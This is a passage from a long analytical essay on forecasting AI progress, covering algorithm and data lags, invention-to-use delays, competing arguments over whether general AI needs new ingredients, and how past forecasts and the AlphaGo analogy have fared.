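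| Watson, 2011 | 20 | 1 | 1, from the release of its servers |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 10, from Monte Carlo tree search | 2 or more, from the human games | About 4, from affordable training |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 3, from the transformer | 49, from the Protein Data Bank | 2, from the release of its training chips |

AlphaFold 2 reverses the pattern, with a dataset much older than its algorithm. Biologists began depositing protein structures in a public archive in 1971, while the program drew on the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. With the two new cases, the average algorithm lag is 15 years and the average dataset lag is 8. The medians are 15.5 and 2.5 years, so the typical case still fits Wissner-Gross's description. But AlphaFold 2's dataset lag of 49 years is no more certain than his own figures. The archive was very small for decades, and dating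 it by its last update, as he did with Watson's documents, would make the lag about zero.

A list of successes also leaves out datasets that led nowhere for a long time. Starting in the 1990s, researchers trained networks on expert Go games and got weak programs. Developers of radiology software have had over 100,000 labelled chest X-rays since 2017, but nobody has yet shown independently that a program can read such images as completely as a radiologist. Leaving out unfinished cases also makes the average lags too short. A method published in 1990 that had produced nothing by 2016 already had a lag of more than 26 years, but could not appear in the table. A fair test would follow every large dataset released in a given year.

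### Changing one ingredient at a time

Experiments can separate ingredients that are mixed together in the historical record. In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network by LeCun and colleagues that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The original was one of the first practical networks to learn all its parameters through training. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a course based on Karpathy's experiment, notes that people had tuned some of the parameters in earlier networks by hand.

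The network has about 9,760 parameters, and its makers trained it on 7,291 small images. The original images are lost, so Karpathy used images from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. He then added modern methods one after another, and separately tried training it on more data.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.09% |
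| With a modern measure of error to minimise | 87 | 4.38% |
| Also with a modern rule for adjusting the numbers | 72 | 3.59% |
| Also with images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| Also with dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 32 | 1.59% |
| Old methods, 50,000 training images | 54 | 2.74% |
| All modern methods, 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.25% |

(Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it cannot lean too heavily on any one of them.)

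Modern methods removed 50 of the 82 errors, and using about seven times as much data removed 28. Methods helped more, the opposite of what Wissner-Gross's hypothesis would suggest. But 29 of those 50 errors disappeared when Karpathy shifted the images to create extra examples, so the effects of better methods and more data are hard to separate even in a network this small.

Both improvements needed more computing. The original training took three days on a workstation, while Karpathy's laptop did it in 90 seconds. With the modern methods, the workstation would have needed almost twelve days. Training on the larger dataset went through it 100 times, so the network had to process an image 5 million times instead of 168,000, which would have taken about three months at the 1989 speed. Karpathy thought that if he had travelled back to 1989, the lack of a bigger computer would eventually have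 stopped him.

The test set is small, so the gap between 32 and 24 errors could be partly due to chance. Karpathy also judged each change by its effect on those same test images, which tends to make the changes he kept look better than they are. A miniature transformer did no better than the old design, and he noted that many later inventions matter only in much larger networks.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied that last effect in language models. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

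They first took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, which were commonly used for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other directly. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to match a mediocre transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. Extrapolating the trends for both networks gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 training budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

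The other large gain, a factor of 3.7 in 2023, came from a change in how developers divide a budget between a bigger network and more text. Altogether, the team could explain a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Better data might explain part of the remaining factor of 6.5.

If these figures are right, a method's publication date is a poor guide to when it becomes useful. Someone who tested the transformer on a small computer in 2017 would have seen a modest improvement, and would have needed a much larger machine to see the rest. A rate of algorithmic progress would also be hard to state, because it depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of one design appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with a slightly older kind of transformer, over which its advantage is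 a constant factor of 2.

The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 are extrapolations across several orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have done better with as many years of tuning. The evidence from such small networks suggests that algorithmic progress has favoured large budgets, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates it by treating this as conclusively shown.

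Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the training data, which the Gundlach team did not. They took one published language model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computing, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

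This supports Wissner-Gross better than his own table does, with two reservations. First, the 2019 recipe already used a transformer, so the experiment starts after the largest change of method. Second, the newer text came mostly from the same web scrapes as the older text. Much of the gain came from better filtering, for instance with a program trained to recognise text that improves a model, so the "data" improvement was partly an improvement in method. Patel and Han add that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, since they have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well.

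In both studies of language models, the gains overlapped. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but together they produced a 7.9-fold gain. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44, but the joint gain they report, a factor of 1.57 a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains from several ingredients will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

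### What became of the 2016 forecast

Wissner-Gross applied his hypothesis to the future. He wrote that we "might already possess the algorithms and hardware" for machines to write long creative works as well as people, complete standardised exams and even pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. If so, machines would need only the right datasets of writing, exams and conversation to do these things within a few years.

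Two of the three capabilities have since arrived. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that the language model GPT-4 had scored well above the pass mark on a simulated US bar exam. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. These results came seven and nine years after the forecast, somewhat longer than "a few". The forecast about creative writing is harder to score because he set no standard of length or quality.

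He was wrong about the ingredients. GPT-4 is a transformer, a design nobody had published in 2016. The hardware he had in mind was not enough either. According to the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the computing that went into notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or almost 20,000-fold from 2016 to 2023. The models also learned mostly from general text, and far less from the collections of exams he described.

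More computing might have replaced the transformer. Suppose developers had kept using LSTMs and needed 352 times as much computing to match the models of 2023. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that takes

ln 352 / ln 4.1 ≈ 4.2 years

The true delay would be longer, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with the budget. The exam results would have come in 2027 or later, assuming investors had kept funding such inefficient models. The forecast came true roughly on time because somebody invented an ingredient that the forecaster had said was unnecessary.

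### Inventions that several people made at once

Historians of technology have also looked for a connection between ingredients and dates by studying multiple invention. If the ingredients set the date of an invention, several people should come up with it at about the same time once those ingredients exist. The list of 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922 includes three parties who found ways to extract aluminium between 1885 and 1887. It also includes De Vries, Correns and Tschermak, who all arrived at the laws of heredity in 1900. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* opens with Alexander Graham Bell filing his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office.

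The heredity case also shows that an overhang can last for decades. Gregor Mendel had presented the same laws in a lecture in 1865, so they were achievable 35 years before three people all found them in 1900.

Chance can produce such coincidences as well, an objection that the historian Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton developed. Suppose each possible discovery attracts many attempts, each with a small chance of success, so that on average it has μ successful discoverers. The probability of exactly k discoverers is then

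P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, 37% of the possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Historians looking back at the discoveries that people made would find that 42% had two or more independent discoverers, and might call those inevitable. Yet 37% of the possible discoveries were never made, despite being equally achievable.

The close dates of independent inventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Once news of an invention spreads, rivals stop working on it or can no longer claim to have invented it independently. Lists of independent inventions therefore mostly include rivals who were nearly finished when the news spread, so the gaps between dates look short whatever caused them.

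Even on the chance account, nobody can succeed without the ingredients, so the list is good evidence that ingredients set the earliest possible date. It is much weaker evidence of how soon after that date somebody will succeed. According to a summary of the 1922 paper, Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place but "unknowable in advance", a view that is of little help in forecasting.

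### From invention to first use

In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) studied 35 products and processes, from Newcomen's steam engine to the zip fastener. He counted the years from when each was first conceived, in roughly its commercial form, to its first commercial use or sale. The mean was 13.6 years and the standard deviation was 16.3, but the intervals are so skewed that the mean is a poor guide. The median in his table is 8 years. Half of the inventions took between 5 and 13 years, and 31 of the 35 took between 3 and 27, though Freon refrigerants took one year and the fluorescent lamp took 79.

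An invention that has already gone unused for years may still have a long wait ahead. Of the 35 inventions, 15 were still unused after 8 years. The median total wait for those 15 was 14 years, so a typical one had 6 years to go. Six were still unused after 14 years, and half of those took at least another 39 years. Enos included only inventions that eventually succeeded. For an idea that may never work, a long wait is also some evidence that it won't.

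A narrower reference class gives a narrower range. Enos also studied nine processes for turning heavy oil into petrol. Seven took between 8 and 13 years, and the other two took 5 and 24. Chemistry as a whole seems slower than his general list. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, cites a count in which fewer than half of 20 major chemical innovations took under ten years from conception to use.

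One of the oil processes shows how much the lag depends on the starting point. In 1929 W. W. Odell applied for a patent on the key idea, a bed of powdered catalyst that flows like a liquid. The first commercial plant opened 13 years later, in 1942. But most of the development took place from 1938 to 1942, after a rival's success gave a group of large oil companies a reason to find an alternative. The lag was about five years if counted from the start of serious work.

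The jet engine has a similar history. Enos dates Frank Whittle's invention to 1929 and Hans von Ohain's to 1934, yet Rolls-Royce and Junkers brought the two engines into use in 1943 and 1944, so the five-year gap had shrunk to one. The war probably influenced when jet engines appeared more than either invention date did, since both governments suddenly wanted them. Enos also thought the wait was shorter when inventors tried to bring their own ideas to market, though he had too few cases to be sure.

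### The range of lags a forecaster can defend

The next table sorts the evidence by the date from which a forecaster starts counting.

| Lag counted from | Cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the key AI method | Wissner-Gross's six, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 | 3 to 25 years |
| Conception of a product | 31 of Enos's 35 inventions | 3 to 27 years |
| A public claim that success is near | Go in 2014, exams and the Turing test in 2016, driving in 2015 | 15 months to more than 10 years, with driving unfinished |
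| Feasibility date, judged afterwards | AlphaGo, AlphaProof's silver medal, the Riemann hypothesis | 6 weeks to 3 years |

Someone who knows only that a promising method has appeared can reasonably estimate that the capability will follow in roughly 3 to 27 years. For a method published in 2026, that means between 2029 and 2053. The median would be 2034 based on Enos's inventions and about 2041 based on the AI cases. The later date is probably too late, because people tend to date famous advances from their earliest precursor.

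The lags from a feasibility date are much shorter, but all three estimates in that row come from people who already knew the ingredients had been enough. The short lags are therefore weaker support than they seem for the argument that a capability is near because its ingredients exist. Musk believed in 2015 that he also knew the ingredients were enough, but his forecast belongs in the row above, where forecasters had to judge for themselves whether anything was missing.

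A forecaster can allow for this by combining the two ranges. Suppose that the capability will certainly arrive within three years if the list of ingredients is complete. If something is missing, suppose that the wait follows Enos's inventions, of which 5 in 35, or 14%, took three years or less. With a probability c that the list is complete, the chance of success within three years is

c + (1 − c) × 0.14

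This gives 57% for a forecaster who is 50% sure of the list, and 31% for one who is 20% sure. Both numbers are too high, because the formula leaves out failed inventions and assumes that a determined team will try. Nearly all the difference between the two forecasters comes from c, which a forecaster can't estimate from a list of past lags.

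## The argument that general AI needs only known ingredients

Anyone forecasting when general AI will arrive first has to estimate how likely it is that every necessary method is already known, and most of the disagreement is about this. Some researchers think developers already have all the methods they need and lack only scale, engineering and time. Others think at least one method is missing, though they disagree about which.

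### What people mean by general AI

General AI, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Many forecasters use the term for a system that matches people at most knowledge work. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, uses a more demanding definition. The system must affect the world as humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out and using the results to build powerful things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires consistent performance on all cognitive tasks, including invention. His test is whether a system could have invented Go, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew.

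A program that did nearly all office work but never had an original scientific idea would meet only the first definition, so two people who expect much the same machines can give dates decades apart.

### From prosaic AI to the four drivers

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a "prosaic" general AI, one that could replicate human behaviour without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He saw no convincing argument that this was impossible, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required people to understand thinking first. He put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10%, which was enough for his argument that safety researchers should prepare for it. He later gave general timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Dwarkesh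 Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

The argument became more concrete in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Performance kept improving with size, though many people had expected diminishing returns at that scale. Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that networks keep gaining new abilities as they are trained with more data and computing power, and that GPT-3 was still tiny by the standards of world spending.

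That year Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, worried that the world was already in an overhang. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment. Any of them could pay for a project 100 times larger, and he expected such projects within months. He thought it was plausible that a model 1,000 times larger would be better than people at a wide range of paid work.

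The money existed, but nine months later no company had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones called his own post "shrill" and said he had found it much harder than he expected to convince the people who controlled the budgets. Branwen had suggested at the time that Google wasn't scaling up because its researchers were too focused on products, and that DeepMind wasn't because it expected to have to reproduce the brain module by module.

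GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 34 months after GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 67 times as much training compute. That means compute grew 4.4-fold a year, only slightly faster than the usual fourfold. A forecaster who ignored the overhang and extended the existing trend would have predicted the larger model's release date more accurately than Jones did.

An entrant in a 2022 essay competition on AI forecasts made a broader case and gave a median date of about 2030. GPT-3 could write working code even though it did a fixed amount of computation for each word and so could not divide very large numbers in one step. The entrant inferred that much of what people call intelligence needs simpler machinery than they had thought. Other network designs also matched transformers of similar size, so progress did not depend on one design.

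The entrant was more than 90% sure that existing hardware would be enough for general AI with the right software. A cluster of about a thousand Nvidia A100 chips could train GPT-3 in a month, and judging by its revenue, Nvidia was selling enough chips for at least three such clusters every day. The right software did not yet exist, but the entrant expected somebody to find it soon, because researchers were still making large gains by following hunches.

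In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added another source of progress, which he called "unhobbling". He meant removing limits that keep a chatbot from using all the ability it has, such as having to answer immediately, being unable to open a web browser and forgetting every conversation. He estimated that computing power and better algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year together, and that unhobbling came on top of that. He thought it plausible that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

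In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress and argued that all of them would keep working through 2028:

- pretraining ever larger models on text
- reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason
- more computation while the model works on an answer
- scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory and tools and lets it plan, act and check the result

He also examined whether the inputs to AI progress could keep growing. Companies could afford the $10 billion training runs he expected by 2028, but the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of American electricity, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. He concluded that either the world would get general AI by about 2030 or progress would slow markedly, and he gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

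In its pure form, the ingredient argument is that the existing parts will work together without any further discovery. The later versions are weaker claims. The 2022 entrant assumed that the missing software would be easy to find. Todd's 2025 forecast allowed for at least one more advance like reasoning models within four years, because the field had been producing one every year or two. This is easier to defend because it doesn't require a complete list of ingredients, but it makes the forecast depend on extrapolating the rate of discovery.

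### Measuring ability that a model already has

Jones's overhang was unspent money, whereas Aschenbrenner's was unused ability in existing models, which researchers can measure. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. For each, they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

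Suppose a model's score on a test rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a better prompt adds d points with no such increase. The compute-equivalent gain is then

G = 10^(d / b)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points and the prompt adds 9, then G = 10^(9/12), or about 5.6. Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Those that involved further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

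If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes 1.2 years to grow fivefold and 2.2 years to grow twentyfold. A typical unused improvement was therefore worth a year or two of ordinary scaling. A gain of that size matters to a company or a safety tester, but it brings general AI close only if scaling would have reached it soon anyway.

METR ran a similar test on agents in 2024. OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 raised its score on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's own improvements to the scaffolding added another 8 points, though that gain could have been due to chance. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the step to reasoning models improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

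Models can also perform better when they use more computation to answer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that this can sometimes replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. The extra computation must be repeated for every answer, so this method makes abilities available earlier but takes more computation each time they are used.

These figures cannot be added together, because the gains overlap with each other and with those from better algorithms and data. Developers also build successful tricks into the next model's training, after which the tricks add much less. The formula also assumes that more training compute would improve the score. If it would not, b is zero and the formula gives no answer. Sceptics suspect that b is close to zero for the tasks they care about most.

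### What the sceptics say is missing

| Person | Missing ingredient | Estimated arrival of general AI | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsviBT | Ideas behind deep understanding | Median about 2075 | 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | A learned model of the physical world, used for planning | "Several years" | 2025 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Learning on the job, reliable computer use | About ten years | October 2025 |
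| Ilya Sutskever | Generalising from few examples as people do | 5 to 20 years | November 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis | Hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, invention | 3 to 5 years | January 2025 |

TsviBT thinks the first general AI will combine a set of significant ideas about intelligence, on the level of gradient descent or universal computation, and suspects that some of them are still missing. Such ideas often build on one another, so hiring more researchers barely speeds up their discovery. He gave a 3 to 10% chance of general AI within about 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45% over the 45 years after that. He stressed that these numbers were rough guesses.

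One common argument for general AI arriving early is that the chance per year must be unusually high now because computing power is growing so fast. TsviBT accepts this reasoning only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks the supply of original thinking about intelligence is not growing nearly as fast.

Another argument is that researchers have now removed the known obstacles that earlier systems faced. He replies that a bridge does not hold weight merely because nobody can name a reason for it to fall. Engineers can expect a new design to work by default if they have built many similar ones, and animal breeders can succeed without understanding genes because they start with working animals that evolution produced. Nobody has built a general AI, so researchers have no proven designs to start from.

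When people also say that developers "just need" one more thing, such as memory or self-play, the version in a research paper may be much weaker than the version their argument requires. For example, AlphaZero played board games against itself, whereas children's play is much richer. A forecaster who counts self-play as a known ingredient because AlphaZero used it hasn't checked whether that version is sufficient.

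The 2022 competition entrant had challenged people who forecast late dates for general AI to explain why recent progress had not changed their minds more. The entrant argued that anyone who still expected it in 2080 must either have previously expected it almost never to arrive or have found nothing surprising in GPT-3. TsviBT answers that people should conclude both that language models are more capable than they expected and that the tasks these models perform need less general intelligence than they had thought. He compares language models with search engines. Someone who did not know how search worked might see a fine poem appear after a few keystrokes and conclude that computers had learned to write poetry.

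This answer explains a lot, but if it is applied to every new success, no success can ever count against the sceptic. Max H, a commenter on TsviBT's essay, also argued against the sceptic that because evolution produced general intelligence by crude trial and error, there cannot be very many separate hard obstacles to it. On this view, language models suggest that people can overcome some of those obstacles far faster than evolution did.

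In 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no amount of training on text would teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. This prediction failed within about a year, when GPT-4 correctly answered a question about that scenario. But a robot needs a much better practical grasp of objects than such an answer shows, and LeCun still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence.

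Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that today's agents can't be taught something once and be expected to remember it. Sutskever, who worked on two of the Go networks that preceded AlphaGo and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks that models generalise far worse than people and that the field has to return to research after years of scaling. TsviBT and Hassabis name related problems. So four of the five people in the table want AI to have some form of lasting learning from limited experience, which makes it the best candidate for a missing ingredient.

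People who agree that something is missing still disagree about the date. Hassabis's list of what is missing is among the longest, yet his date was the earliest, with about even odds by 2030 as of July 2025. One critic found this inconsistent because researchers were already publishing on hierarchical planning in the early 1990s. That is weak evidence of a long wait, since methods in earlier cases also sat unused for decades until there was enough computing power or data. Hassabis had also listed reasoning in January 2025, and models became much better at it over the following year through more training of a kind developers already knew. Some items on such lists therefore need only more of a known ingredient, while others may need new ideas, and it is hard to tell in advance which is which.

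### Erdil's alternative: judge the task, not the current system

Erdil criticises forecasters on both sides for starting from what AI can do today. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over only tasks whose rules a programmer could write down, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Later writers described AI as cheap prediction because the systems of the mid-2010s were good at prediction.

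Erdil's main recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the finding that language models could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages. Acemoglu assumed that automating 23% of that work would be profitable and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. These figures imply that AI will raise economic output by less than 1% over ten years. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better language model, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks that current systems cannot do at all.

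For those tasks he would ask how much computing the brain uses, how much data exists and how much it costs to find out whether an attempt succeeded. For most of them, he thinks developers lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and he estimates when they might find one:

1. Evolution found such an algorithm, and the size of the genome suggests that it would fit in well under 100 megabytes.
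2. Physical limits mean that evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it.
3. AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by early 2025, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.
4. If the discovery is equally likely in each tenfold step between the present total and the limit, the chance of success by 2030 is the number of steps covered divided by the number remaining.

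With the higher starting total, this gives

P = log₁₀(1,000) / (45 − 30) = 3 / 15 = 20%

The lower starting total gives 3/19, or 16%. Erdil halves the result to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He expects the true figure to be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The answer depends heavily on the limit, which is very loose. If evolution needed only 10⁴⁰ operations, the chance rises to 30%. The calculation also counts all AI computing as a search for better algorithms, though most of it is used to train and run systems with familiar designs.

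TsviBT objects to the underlying comparison. He expects a simulated evolution to stall before anything interesting happens unless its designers first make real conceptual progress. Simulating the world in more detail might help, but the extra computation would cancel out the reductions that were supposed to make the search feasible. Erdil and TsviBT therefore agree that an algorithm is missing, but disagree about how far computing power can substitute for insight in finding it.

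Erdil's approach also predicts that AI should first do well at tasks where it has more data than people do and where human abilities are not highly refined. Evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years but has had hardly any time to refine scientific ability. He therefore expected AI to become good at scientific reasoning early, whereas a 2023 study had treated scientific skill as a protection against automation. Results in mathematics since he wrote in March 2025 fit his predicted order, as does the slow spread of driverless cars. He deserves only partial credit, though, because models were already improving quickly at mathematics by then.

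### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Some came from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, and others from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes an unusually fast route to general AI. The table gives the results outside mathematics.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
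| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
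| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

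*AI 2027* laid out a scenario, and its authors have since found that events moved 70 to 90% as fast. At that pace, something the scenario placed in October 2026, 18 months after publication, would happen between December 2026 and about May 2027. That is very accurate for such an aggressive forecast. But *AI 2027* was built around its authors' single most likely date for general AI, which was earlier than their median, so events running slightly behind the scenario does not mean that their median was too early.

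Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, discusses a longer record of forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a story about the years up to 2026. He correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. His estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run of 2024 was also close. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, expecting a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

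### Audits or trend lines?

Nardo attributes the good technical forecasts to "taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning extending exponential trends even when the result sounded like science fiction. Todd similarly says his numbers were too low largely because he had hedged between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. His list of drivers was right, but he couldn't determine from it which trend to extend.

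The audit did help in judging whether the trend could continue, since a trend lasts only while its inputs keep growing. In 2025 many people expected a shortage of data or money to stop it. Todd had checked each of the four drivers and concluded that none would run out before 2028, and so far he has been right. Kokotajlo also needed more than a trend line to forecast agents, because in 2021 there was no data on agents' past progress to extrapolate. He had to think about what people could build by combining a language model with memory and tools.

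None of this tests whether the known ingredients are enough for general AI. Nobody has scored a forecast of general AI as correct, and the events in the table are compatible with scepticism. Someone who thinks deep understanding is missing can still expect better scores on programming tests, because these tests are short and easy to mark, and developers train their models for such tasks. The five successes also share a cause, so they are far from independent tests. If progress had slowed in 2025, nearly all the optimistic forecasts would have failed.

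A rough calculation shows how much the record should move an undecided forecaster. Suppose that progress this fast had an 80% chance if the known ingredients are enough and a 50% chance if something is missing. Someone who started at even odds should now believe that the ingredients are enough with probability

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

The 80% and 50% are guesses. A reader who thinks a missing ingredient would have slowed progress on benchmarks by now would lower the 50%, and would then be more confident that the known ingredients are enough.

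### What would change minds

Todd's 2025 argument can be tested by the time money, electricity, chips and researchers become scarce, which he expected to happen between about 2028 and 2032. If these inputs keep growing until then and AI systems still cannot carry out long, loosely defined projects, the most natural explanation is a missing ingredient. Evidence of one could come sooner if the tasks AI can complete stopped getting longer while spending kept rising. If spending collapsed first, because of a recession or a war over Taiwan, a slowdown would be weak evidence for or against a missing ingredient.

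After some pressure from another commenter, TsviBT named three things that he expects AI not to do soon:

- come up by itself with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science by itself
- match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data

The third is the easiest to check. TsviBT would not count a small model that learned from a larger model's internal activity, because the larger model had already used the data. The first may soon be testable, since AI has now proved famous conjectures, but a proof need not contain a new concept, and mathematicians are still studying the longest proofs. TsviBT has complained that critics accuse him of moving the goalposts whenever he explains why an example does not count. Both sides could reduce that problem by agreeing on a panel of mathematicians before seeing the results.

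For Karpathy and Sutskever, the telling evidence would be an assistant that learns an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does, and retains what it has learned. If developers achieved this by scaling up current training methods, the case that known ingredients are enough would be much stronger. If they first had to invent a new way to learn, the sceptics would have been right that an ingredient was missing, even if general AI arrived by 2030.

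Erdil's estimate is the hardest to refute by waiting. He gives human-level AI a 10 to 20% chance of arriving by 2030, so its absence then would be only slight evidence against his method. His predicted order is easier to test. If general-purpose household robots matched human dexterity before AI could run a scientific research project unaided, that would be strong evidence against his way of judging difficulty.

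## What can be inferred from a single historical case

Ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, writers cite the match both to argue that general AI is close and to argue that it isn't.

### How people use AlphaGo today

For the match's anniversary in March 2026, Hassabis wrote that it had signalled that DeepMind "now had the techniques to begin tackling real-world scientific problems". He expects AlphaGo's search and planning to be critical for general AI, combined with models of the physical world and specialised tools. As evidence, he lists later DeepMind systems. AlphaProof is the most similar to AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve searches through computer code for faster algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices. The AI co-scientist has several agents debate hypotheses, and it independently reached an idea about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing and testing.

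Some of these systems resemble AlphaGo much less than others do. A computer can run and time the code that AlphaEvolve writes, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game, but there is no such test for whether a hypothesis about bacteria is true. Hassabis also concedes that DeepMind's scientific models are highly specialised and that true invention will require more than AlphaGo had.

Other researchers use AlphaGo's name for a type of event, as in the 2025 paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. According to a summary by Xu, a co-author, in *ASI-Arch*, an automated system ran 1,773 experiments on new neural network designs, used more than 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that the team calls state-of-the-art. That is about 11 GPU-hours per experiment, which is enough only for small networks. Xu's own experiments used networks with 20 million parameters. Gundlach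 and colleagues found that a design's advantage can depend heavily on scale, so a design that wins at 20 million parameters may not win in a large model. AlphaGo's result was also easier to trust, because it came against a strong opponent who was trying to win.

In ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says the AlphaGo match forced people to reset their expectations of what AI could do.

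Tobias Baumann drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018). He argued that if general AI were less than ten years away, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. But AlphaGo was already more than two years old, and he had seen nothing comparable since. He put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2%.

A calculation with made-up rates shows how this argument works. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, once a year on average if general AI is near and once every three years if it is not. The chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. Baumann was writing in about late November 2018, 2.7 years after the match. The chance of seeing no breakthrough in that time is 7% if general AI is near and 41% if it is not. Someone who started with a 10% chance that it was near should have lowered this to about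 2%, which agrees with Baumann's figure.

The result depends on counting zero breakthroughs. The transformer dates from 2017, and nearly all the systems that people now discuss as steps towards general AI use it. If it counts as one breakthrough, the same calculation gives 5%. If AlphaGo Zero counts as a second, the figure rises to 14%, so the evidence now favours the view Baumann was arguing against. In 2018 few people could have known that the transformer should count.

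### Source, target and conditions

An analogy uses a source case, whose outcome is known, to forecast the outcome of a target case. It supports the forecast only to the extent that the target shares the conditions that made the source case turn out as it did. Two tasks may both look hard to people, or both use neural networks, without sharing any of those conditions.

The table compares Go with three possible targets.

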